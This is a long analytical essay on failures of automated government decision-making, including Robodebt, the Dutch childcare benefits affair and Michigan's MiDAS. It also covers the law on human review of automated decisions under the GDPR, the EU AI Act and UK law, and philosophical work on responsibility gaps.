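Averaging goes wrong because the benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose, with invented figures and a simplified rule, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. A woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and correctly receives $500 in each. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights, or $26,000 in all. The software divides this by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight, calculates that she should have received $450 less in every fortnight she claimed, and bills her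 for $5,850, although she owes nothing. A woman who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same annual total, so that figure alone can't tell the two apart.

*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, in The Conversation, points out that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. In the case that ended the scheme, the government had averaged Deanna Amato's income for the 2012 financial year over 26 fortnights. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, it claimed about $2,900 from her, sent notices to an old address and then took her $1,700 tax refund. When she went to court, the government cut the debt to $1.48.

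Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Although the claims were unlawful, an unknown number of these people had been overpaid and did owe something. When officials recalculated certain debts from payslips, the new figure was at least as high as the amount they had already collected.

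In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the Royal Commission's account of what happened next. In February 2015, officials told ministers in writing that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the legal changes. By 3 March, the draft for cabinet did not mention averaging, and its writers claimed that no new law was necessary. The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal advice had apparently been reversed.

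The government had more chances to stop the scheme in 2017. The department paused the system in January to make improvements. By the end of May, a tribunal had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions, but the government kept relying on it and did not appeal to a court that could have settled the question for everyone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) criticised the system's usability and transparency but concluded that it complied with the law. Alan Tudge, the minister then in charge of the department, used information about claimants in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. The scheme continued until November 2019, two months after the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

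The government cancelled the debts, promised refunds and paid A$112 million in the first settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved a second, worth up to A$548.5 million. People who had repaid unlawful debts can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which can include up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. People who became mentally ill after losing someone close to them can also claim if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. The last payments are due by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme started. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government had no lawful claim to, and taxpayers bear the rest.

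In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that Mark Withnell engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officials preparing the cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson did so by intentionally misleading the ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, former head of the Department of Human Services. The Anti-Corruption Commission referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

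The people who designed Robodebt had a different stake in it from the claimants. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the Royal Commission described pressure for savings spreading down through the departments. A senior official on a steady salary was also badly placed to notice the fault, because the software would have got the right answer if it had averaged her own pay.

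The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that senior staff spend some time serving claimants, which fits the old argument that rulers need to know what their rules do. It also recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovering benefit debts, because it saw no reason to treat claimants differently from other debtors. Here the Commission was asking for equal standing, which a legislature can grant without changing who makes the decisions.

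### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the most damaging error was a legal rule that officials applied and judges upheld. The state paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and later checked what they had spent. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the cost, the tax administration often reclaimed the whole year's allowance.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000. The state pays 90%, or €10,800, and the parents owe the remaining €1,200 but pay €300 too little. If the state covered 90% of the €11,700 that the provider received, it would owe €10,530 and the parents would have to return €270. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to return the full €10,800, which is 40 times as much.

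From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning risk model to pick allowance applications for manual review, with Dutch nationality as one of its indicators. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the staff who reviewed high-scoring applications were not told why the scores were high. But much of the harm did not begin with the model. In one early case, an anti-fraud team stopped the allowances of about 300 families because they used the same childcare agency.

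The national ombudsman criticised that operation in August 2017. Earlier that year, a legal adviser inside the tax administration had written that the administration had treated those parents wrongly and should compensate them. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 and later acknowledged that it should have changed course sooner. Its judges were human, independent and able to stop the practice, but they thought the law required it.

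A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed to the harm. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. It offered each at least €30,000, and the total cost is billions of euros. The data protection authority fined the tax administration, another public body, €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government and became secretary general of NATO in 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration.

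### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' reports with their employers'. When the two conflicted, it could find a claimant guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case.

One of MiDAS's methods closely resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages quarterly, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a man earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other nine. His wages average $400 a week over the 13 weeks, so he appears to have hidden $400 of wages in every week he claimed. The system would then send him an online questionnaire. If he didn't answer within ten days, perhaps because he had stopped claiming and no longer checked the account, it could treat his silence as evidence of fraud. The penalty was usually four times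 the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a bill for $5,000, plus interest.

The state later reviewed nearly 63,000 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. It judged that 85% of the 40,195 fully automatic findings were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the figures don't measure how much staff improved the decisions, but they do show that errors were common even when staff were involved. A wrong finding of fraud doesn't mean that the claimant had received the correct amount, since people can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

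Claimants and a trade union sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings that summer. It refunded about $21 million. The agency's director was moved to another job in 2017. In 2022 the state supreme court held that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million that year.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
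|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Software spread annual income over fortnights | Officials reclaimed a whole allowance over a small shortfall; a risk model helped select cases | Software spread quarterly wages over weeks and treated silence as fraud |
| People affected | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | More than 40,000 recognised parents | Tens of thousands of wrong fraud findings |
| Who knew | Government lawyers in 2014; ministers received a warning in 2015 | A legal adviser and the ombudsman in 2017 | The agency, at the latest when claimants sued in 2015 |
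| Who could have stopped it | Ministers and department heads | Ministers, parliament, the tax administration and the highest administrative court | The agency's managers and the state government |
| How long it lasted | Over four years | All-or-nothing rule until 2019; risk model from 2013 to 2020 | Nearly two years |
| Who paid | Taxpayers, through refunds and settlements of up to A$660.5 million | Taxpayers, through billions of euros in compensation and related costs | The state, through about $21 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement |
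| Those in charge | Two officials found seriously corrupt in 2026; nobody referred for prosecution | Cabinet resigned in 2021; its leader returned to office | Director moved in 2017 |

In each case the state demanded evidence that claimants had trouble producing, and treated missing evidence as a reason to take their money. Software made it easy to do this to many thousands of people at once. Legislators or managers could remove the presumption against claimants and keep the software.

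### Windrush and the Finnish tax return

Officials can do similar harm without an algorithm. People who had settled in Britain from the Caribbean and other Commonwealth countries before 1973 had a right to stay, but the Home Office had given many of them no document to prove it. From 2012, ministers set out to make life harder for people without legal status, and new laws required landlords and employers to check people's status. Long-settled residents lost jobs, homes and medical care. Home Office staff often asked them for documents for every year they had lived in the country, much as Robodebt required payslips from old jobs.

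By 2018 the Home Office had found that it had detained or removed 164 people from the Caribbean who may have had a right to be in Britain. Wendy Williams's *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (2020) called the harm foreseeable and avoidable. The home secretary, Amber Rudd, resigned in 2018 after wrongly telling a parliamentary committee that there were no targets for removals. The compensation scheme had paid out more than £100 million by 2025.

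The Windrush scandal is evidence that putting people back in charge of decisions would not be enough to prevent harm like Robodebt's, because human officials heard individual stories and still refused to believe them. It does not show that software is harmless. It also fits the argument about exposure quite well, since a minister with a British passport would not have had to prove where she lived in 1981.

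By contrast, Finland's income tax system handles millions of people every year with little public dispute. The tax administration uses reports from employers, banks and pension funds to fill in people's tax returns before sending them out. Anyone with nothing to correct can do nothing, and software completes most assessments.

Annual income tax suits automation because it is calculated from a year's total wages. Australia used the same kind of total to assess a fortnightly benefit, so accurate tax records could still produce a false debt. Finnish taxpayers can also compare the completed return with their own records before they owe anything.

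Another difference is that ministers, judges and the tax administration's own programmers receive these assessments too, so an error in assessing ordinary salaries would soon affect someone with the power to fix it. This may be one reason the system works, which would support the argument that deciders should live under their decisions. But simple rules and good data might be enough to explain its record.

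Although this system succeeded, Finland's deputy parliamentary ombudsman found in 2019 that its automated assessments lacked a proper legal basis and left it unclear which official was responsible for them. Parliament then passed general rules on automated decisions, which took effect in 2023. Denmark abandoned its tax authority's automated debt-collection system in 2015 after lawyers found that it had been collecting debts unlawfully.

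### Machines with official titles

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement. He promised it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain documents.

The title "minister" exaggerates Diella's legal position. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human official answers for what it does. Rama also said that tender decisions would be transferred to Diella gradually. The announcement is not evidence that the software has chosen any contractor. Checking that would require the records of particular tenders.

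The people who build a program and supply its information can take bribes, even though the program can't. In December 2025 the head of the state agency that developed Diella was put under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging at the agency. The allegations concern the agency's own contracts and do not show that anyone tampered with Diella, but they illustrate why Locke would have focused on whoever controls the machine.

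Reports of robot judges also tend to be exaggerated. In 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing one for disputes worth less than €7,000. The story spread widely, but in 2022 the country's justice ministry said it was not developing a robot judge. It was looking at ways to automate procedural steps, including in the handling of undisputed payment claims.

China's courts use AI far more, for tasks such as finding similar cases and drafting documents. But in December 2022 the Supreme People's Court instructed them to use AI only to assist judges, who remain responsible for their rulings. This makes it less likely that machines formally decide the millions of cases in the Chinese government's claim, though busy judges may still sign drafts without reading them closely.

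Argentine courts have used ChatGPT to draft rulings, which creates a real risk that judges will sign decisions without exercising their own judgment. In October 2025, an appeals court in the province of Chubut annulled a theft conviction after finding that the judgment still contained a phrase from an AI program offering a passage ready to copy and paste. The error came to light only because the judge had forgotten to delete that phrase. The program had no legal authority to decide the case, yet the defendant could not tell how much of the decision was the judge's own.

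### Failures that inquiries find and successes that nobody studies

Inquiries begin after harm has occurred, so their reports can't show how often automated systems cause it. Suppose a country has 200 automated programmes, of which 10 end in scandal, and 40 run by hand, of which 5 do. A reader who knows only about the scandals will see twice as many automated failures as human ones, but the failure rate is 5% for the automated programmes and 12.5% for those run by hand. Different totals could reverse that ranking, and for most governments nobody has counted how many programmes of each kind there are.

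A lack of scandal doesn't prove that a programme works either, because the people it harms may not have found each other. Robodebt attracted little public attention for much of its first 18 months. Some people who get a small bill will pay it without checking, and some might likewise accept a tax assessment that leaves out a deduction.

An inquiry's findings also depend on which documents it can obtain. In his 2021 judgment, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known Robodebt was unlawful, and he preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up". The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public. After considering them, Beach thought in a later judgment that the case that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully was even stronger for the period from 2017 than for 2015. In a country without a commission that can compel evidence, the milder account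 might never have been revised.

These cases also cannot show whether officials would have acted differently if they had faced the consequences themselves. None of the three governments ran the same programme under two groups of officials, with only one group at risk of being billed. Ministers with irregular earnings might have stopped averaging incomes sooner, but the files include no ministers in that position.

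Random audits would fill part of this gap. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could pick cases at random from every programme, automated or not, and have reviewers work out the right answer without seeing the original one. It would then count failures that drew no complaints, as well as successes that went unnoticed.

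## Review of the single decision by a person

Review by a person is the most common safeguard and is simpler than a random audit. The reviewer either approves each decision before it takes effect or reconsiders it when someone objects. European law makes parts of this practice a legal right, but a claimant's rights often depend on whether a person was really involved in the first decision.

### Article 22 and the meaning of "solely"

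Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a national or EU law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. Benefit offices would usually need such a law, because someone who depends on the money can't freely refuse.

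In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the agency. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union called Article 22 of the GDPR a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The court also held that a law authorising automated decisions must let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and challenge the result.

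The court rejected that defence. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. When a client relies so strongly on a score, calculating the score is itself the automated decision. Otherwise SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The case concerned private lending, but the same reasoning could cover a benefits office whose staff refuse nearly everyone a program flags. It would be much harder to apply to bail scores like those in Utah, where judges agreed with the recommendation less than half the time. Many offices probably fall in between, and the court didn't say what rate of agreement is high enough.

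The word "solely" also gives agencies a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. If a person makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply and the claimant loses its protections. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 are meant to prevent this by requiring a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. SCHUFA also helps, because it requires courts to examine what usually happens after the score arrives.

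### An explanation that someone can use

A right to challenge a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know how it was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her too great a risk. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and showed her a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the refusal had been based on a quite different profile.

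The EU judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. A national law can't decide in advance that the trade secret always takes priority.

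The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This would work well for the worker earning $480 a week whom a program refused because her month had five paydays. If her letter said that she would have qualified with four paydays, she or an adviser could quickly see that something was wrong. It would work badly for the Robodebt claimant, who needed to know the procedure. A letter saying that the debt would have been smaller if the claimant had earned less that year would have been true, but it would have left out the averaging that created the debt.

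In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states dropped that change. The EU doesn't appear to have amended the article since, so the SCHUFA ruling still describes the law.

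### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems. These include software that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits or to reclaim payments, and software that helps courts apply the law to the facts of a case. *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override the system or stop it. Article 26 requires the agency that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

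An overseer with all of this would be better placed than many of the participants in the experiments on automated advice. But neither article sets a minimum time for each case or requires an agency to measure how many wrong decisions its overseers catch. An agency could train its staff well and still give them far too many cases to review.

The two articles were due to apply to benefit and court systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law of 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless the design changes significantly before then. If an older system refuses someone in 2029, these duties may therefore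 not yet apply to it.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a person's right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is broader than Article 22 in that it applies even when an official made the final decision, but it does not require anyone to reconsider the case.

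It isn't clear when Article 86 starts to help benefit claimants. The amending law didn't include it among the postponed provisions, which suggests it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and an agency could argue that until then there are no high-risk systems to explain. A court will probably have to settle the point.

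The AI Act also doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was ordinary arithmetic, so the same scheme would probably fall outside the Act today. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit and could still apply. A claimant with a false debt needs an explanation just as much when simple software produced it as when sophisticated software did.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

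Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU but has since loosened them. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. An organisation can now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

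Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. An agency can fully automate a decision that relies on such data only with the person's explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision either is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. A claim for disability benefit therefore has somewhat more protection than an ordinary unemployment claim. The difference may be small in practice, since Parliament can supply the legal basis.

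Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, which is a better test than whether a person signed the decision letter. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. Because the government also runs the benefits system, it could propose that a quick check by its own staff counts.

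The Act's rules for the intelligence services use a weak definition, under which a decision is entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. A decision would not count as entirely automated if an analyst had a reject button, even if she had never pressed it.

Another exception lets the police withhold the usual safeguards when telling a suspect about a decision would, for example, damage an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect gets a human review without having to ask for one, but he may never learn that it took place, so he can't question the person who did it.

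### People who only seem to decide

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who also helped to develop the argument for role-reversibility, examined a related problem with Karen Levy and Daniel Susser in *Strange Loops* (2019). They distinguish between whether a human controls a decision and whether a human appears to. The two usually match, as with a jury, which is plainly human, or a parking barrier, which is plainly automatic. The paper focuses on cases where they differ.

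The acting chairman in the humanities grants case, whose name was on the termination letters, only appeared to decide. A person's decision can also be presented as a machine's. Suppose an agency's website tells a claimant that "the system" has refused her, when a contractor read her file and rejected it because he found her story implausible. She might spend weeks looking for a data error instead of answering the contractor's doubts.

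Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser argue that such mismatches make it harder for individuals to decide how to deal with an automated system and for the public to govern automation. Both problems are serious in a benefits office. An official's name on a letter may discourage appeals, and voters and legislators can hardly debate how much of the welfare system to automate if every file records a human decision.

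The appearance of human involvement can do harm even if the software is accurate. If an agency admitted that nobody had read a claimant's file, it would be honest, but the claimant would still need someone who could look at it. To find out whether a reviewer is deciding, a court could ask how long she spends on each case, what she sees apart from the software's recommendation, and what happens when she rejects it. Without this information, a low rate of disagreement proves little, because it could mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking.

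### Doubts about a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq concludes that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the state's duty to treat people as individuals, or harm to third parties. He favours a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which would deal with concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

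A right to a human decision may leave people with worse decisions if software makes fewer mistakes than people do. Software can also accept a claimant's evidence and print its reasons, while juries don't have to give reasons. Officials generalise too, and an official who distrusts students isn't treating a student as an individual.

Huq's doubts are especially damaging to the European and British laws, which promise a human reviewer but say little about who that person must be. Anyone persuaded by the argument from equal standing would want a reviewer who could be in the claimant's place. Under these laws, however, a contractor abroad who could never claim the benefit can meet the requirement for "human intervention" just as a former claimant can.

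But one person would find it difficult to use a right to a well-calibrated machine. Finding out whether a program is well calibrated takes thousands of cases, and Robert Austin had only his own refusal and a telephone. A well-calibrated program can also be wrong about him. If 29 of every 100 people with certain traits have an error in their claim, the other 71 don't, and each of them needs someone to look at their payslips. This seems a better reason for human review than a general claim that people decide better than machines. It requires only that a person can reopen a decision when the facts are in dispute, not that a person makes the first decision.

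### Eight reviewers and 100,000 decisions

Whether review improves decisions depends partly on how much time reviewers have. In the invented benefits agency, software makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2,000 wrong. Suppose eight reviewers can each spend 1,600 hours a year on files, 12,800 hours in total. If they have to approve every decision, they have about 7.7 minutes for each.

The error rates in this example are assumed for illustration. Suppose that reviewers, spending 7.7 minutes per decision, catch 40% of the software's 2,000 errors and wrongly reverse 1% of its 98,000 correct decisions. They correct 800 errors but add 980 of their own. The agency ends the year with 2,180 wrong decisions, 180 more than without reviewers.

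Now suppose the same eight people hear only appeals. They receive 10,000 a year, 1,000 of them from people whose cases the software got wrong, and have 77 minutes for each. With more time, and with claimants pointing out what they think went wrong, the reviewers might catch 70% of the errors. If they still wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions they see, they correct 700 errors and add 90.

| | No review | Approval of every decision | Appeals only |
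|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a person reads | 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Minutes for each case | – | 7.7 | 77 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 800 | 700 |
| Errors added | 0 | 980 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions left | 2,000 | 2,180 | 1,390 |

Appeals leave the fewest wrong decisions here, but 1,000 of the remaining 1,390 affect people who never appealed, so nobody reviews their files. These people may have moved and missed the letter, believed what it said, or had no time to argue. If reviewers caught 90% of the errors on appeal, the total would fall by 200. If another 500 of the wronged people appealed in place of people with correct decisions, it would fall by 355 with the same reviewers. A clearer letter or a longer deadline could therefore reduce errors more than better training.

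The two kinds of review also add different errors. A reviewer who reverses a correct refusal on appeal pays someone who doesn't qualify. If reviewers check every decision, however, some of their 980 mistakes could take money away from people whom the software had rightly approved.

An agency could also have its reviewers read every refusal and no approvals. Suppose there are 25,000 refusals and all 2,000 errors are among them. The reviewers would have about 31 minutes for each file. If they still wrongly reversed 1% of correct decisions, they would add 230 errors. They would leave fewer wrong decisions than the appeals system if they caught more than 42% of the software's errors. That is only slightly more than the share they caught when they had to approve every decision and had a quarter of the time for each file. Claimants would not need to notice an error for the reviewers to correct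 it. However, the reviewers would not catch overpayments, which can later become debts, and every refusal would be delayed until someone had read the file.

A promise that "a person reviews every decision" should worry a claimant if the number of reviewers hasn't grown with the number of decisions.

### What approval and appeals can provide

Neither form of review exposes the reviewer to the decision's consequences. She may be a permanent official with a secure income, and none of the European or British laws requires otherwise. A government could choose reviewers differently. British tribunals that hear appeals about disability benefits have long included a member with personal or professional experience of disability, alongside a judge and a doctor. That gives the tribunal some of the knowledge Aristotle expected from people who had lived under a rule, and some of these members may need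 the same benefits.

A reviewer's approval before the decision provides little accountability to the claimant. She usually doesn't know who approved the refusal, and the reviewer answers to a manager rather than to her. An appeal to an independent tribunal provides more, because the agency has to explain its decision to people who can question and overturn it. An internal appeal is weaker if the reviewer reports to the manager whose targets produced the refusal.

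Under approval, a reviewer can correct an error before the claimant loses any money, whereas a correction on appeal may come after she has missed three months' rent. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that states must offer a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments, since a person cut off by mistake may have nothing to live on while she waits. Another solution is to keep paying until the appeal ends. If each of the 10,000 appellants received $500 a month for three months, this would cost $15 million, of which $13.5 million would go to people whom the software had correctly refused. The agency might recover some of that later, but demanding it back from poor claimants would cause new hardship.

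A reviewer can usually correct only the case in front of her. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected Robodebt's averaging without ending it, and the same could happen in the invented agency. A reviewer who finds the payday error in 30 appeals can pay those 30 people, but unless she can also get the program changed, the program will refuse the next worker whose month has five paydays.

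## Who should answer for the system as a whole

An appeal reviewer usually can't change a faulty program. In a benefits agency, it may be hard to say who should fix it, because the vendor, the managers, the minister and the legislature all helped to shape it.

### When nobody had control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves the blame. Matthias held that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts, being able to decide freely and having alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine hands control to its user through the operating instructions. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

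Matthias thought this arrangement fails for machines that keep learning in use. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building gave a command that caused the delay. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Such a system learns by trial and error, so it will make some mistakes even if its designers do everything right. The result is a responsibility gap, an outcome for which nobody can properly hold any single agent responsible.

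Robodebt doesn't fit this description, because its averaging was simple arithmetic, and Matthias noted that people can inspect and correct a program that stores its knowledge as explicit rules. A risk score with fixed weights doesn't change in use either, so an agency can try it on thousands of old cases before launch. The gap is more plausible for a model that retrains itself on each month's claims.

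Even then, somebody chose to use the program. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, but a benefits agency can usually keep its staff or use fixed rules. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) describes how some philosophers trace responsibility back to an earlier choice of this kind. On their view, a drunk driver can be responsible for a crash he couldn't control, because he had control when he decided to drink. Tracing has a limit, though. A manager who adopts a carefully tested program with a 2% error rate is responsible for taking that risk with other people's income, but it would be odd to say that she wronged each refused claimant individually, as a clerk does by refusing a claim without reading it.

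### Blame that lands on the nearest person

*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) separates compensation from blame. Many legal tests award damages only for harm the defendant could reasonably have foreseen, and a learning machine's behaviour may not be foreseeable. A legislature can solve this with strict liability, which makes an organisation pay whether or not it was at fault, or with an insurance fund. Neither remedy gives anyone grounds to punish, because on the retributive view Danaher describes, people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm, recklessly ignored the risk or were grossly negligent.

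Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms, even when doing so leaves them worse off. People also tend to see an agent behind events that no agent caused. He argues that when a robot harms someone, people will look for a culprit, but nobody may meet the conditions for deserving punishment. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) tries to discredit the intuitions that lead people to want retribution in such cases. If it succeeds, nobody has to satisfy the wish to punish, but a government will still have to deal with that wish after a scandal.

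Blame can fall on whoever was closest to the harm, even if that person had little control over the machine they oversaw. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they can absorb the blame and protect the organisation, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A caseworker who has under eight minutes for each file is in this position. If she approves a refusal that ruins a family, her name is in the file, but the name of the manager who set her workload probably isn't.

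Loi and Spielkamp hold that blaming or punishing a badly trained official does not achieve accountability. They add that accountability is only nominal if the public can question the agency but not a developer whose own goals shaped the software. An inquiry could ask whether another competent caseworker, with the same few minutes and information on the screen, would have approved the same refusal. If so, it should question whoever set those conditions.

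### Who could have decided otherwise

Responsibility gaps can also arise when everyone involved is human, because of how they share a decision. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, proved which arrangements have such gaps. They model a decision as a tree. At each branching point, one or more people choose an action, and their combined choices determine which branch follows. Every path ends in "yes" or "no".

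A person can force a result from a given point in a process if she has a plan that leads to it whatever the others do. She is responsible for the final result if she could have forced the opposite result at some point the process actually reached.

Their first example is the two-key rule for American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. If the president orders a launch, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that one person can't turn both. If the missiles fly, all three people are responsible, since each could have prevented it. Suppose instead that an enemy attacks and the president doesn't order a launch. He couldn't have forced one, because either officer might have refused to turn a key, and neither officer could have forced one alone, so nobody is responsible for the failure to respond. The same is true if the president gives the order and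 one officer doesn't turn her key, because the other might have refused too.

The opposite result occurs when a dean can delegate a decision to a committee. Suppose she can approve a proposal, reject it, or hand it to three colleagues who decide by majority in a paper ballot. By this definition, no committee member is individually responsible for the result, because none of them can force it. The dean is responsible however the committee votes, because she could have decided either way herself, so she can't avoid responsibility for an unpopular decision by delegating it.

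Naumov and Tao call someone a dictator at a point in a process if she can force either "yes" or "no" from there. A process is an elected dictatorship if every path passes through a point with a dictator, who may be a different person on different paths. They prove that a process has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

A dictator could have forced the opposite of whatever happened, so she is responsible for it. For the converse, take a process without gaps and find the first point on a path where someone can force a result. Suppose Ann can force "yes" there but not "no". She can follow her plan for "yes" while the others respond so that she never gains the power to force "no". Nobody else can gain it either, because two people can't have the power to force opposite results from the same point. The process then ends in "yes" although nobody was ever able to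 force "no", which is a gap. Since the process has no gaps, Ann must have been able to force both results.

The theorem can be applied to a benefits agency where a claim must pass three checks before payment. The vendor's program screens the claim, a caseworker confirms the facts, and a manager releases the money. A refusal at any step ends the process. The vendor counts as one of the decision-makers because it decides through its program.

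| How the claim ends | Who could have forced the opposite result |
|---|---|
| The program refuses it | Nobody |
| The caseworker refuses it | Nobody |
| The manager refuses it | The manager |
| All three approve it | The vendor, the caseworker and the manager |

Most refused claimants may therefore have nobody to hold responsible. If the program turns a claim down, the vendor can truthfully say it couldn't have guaranteed payment, because the caseworker or the manager might have refused anyway. If the agency pays someone who doesn't qualify, all three are responsible and can blame one another. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, warn that shared responsibility can create a "circle of blame". They prove that when people act in turn and know what the others have done, only an elected dictatorship can avoid shared responsibility. Some elected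 dictatorships still allow it, so ensuring that someone is always responsible doesn't guarantee that one person will answer.

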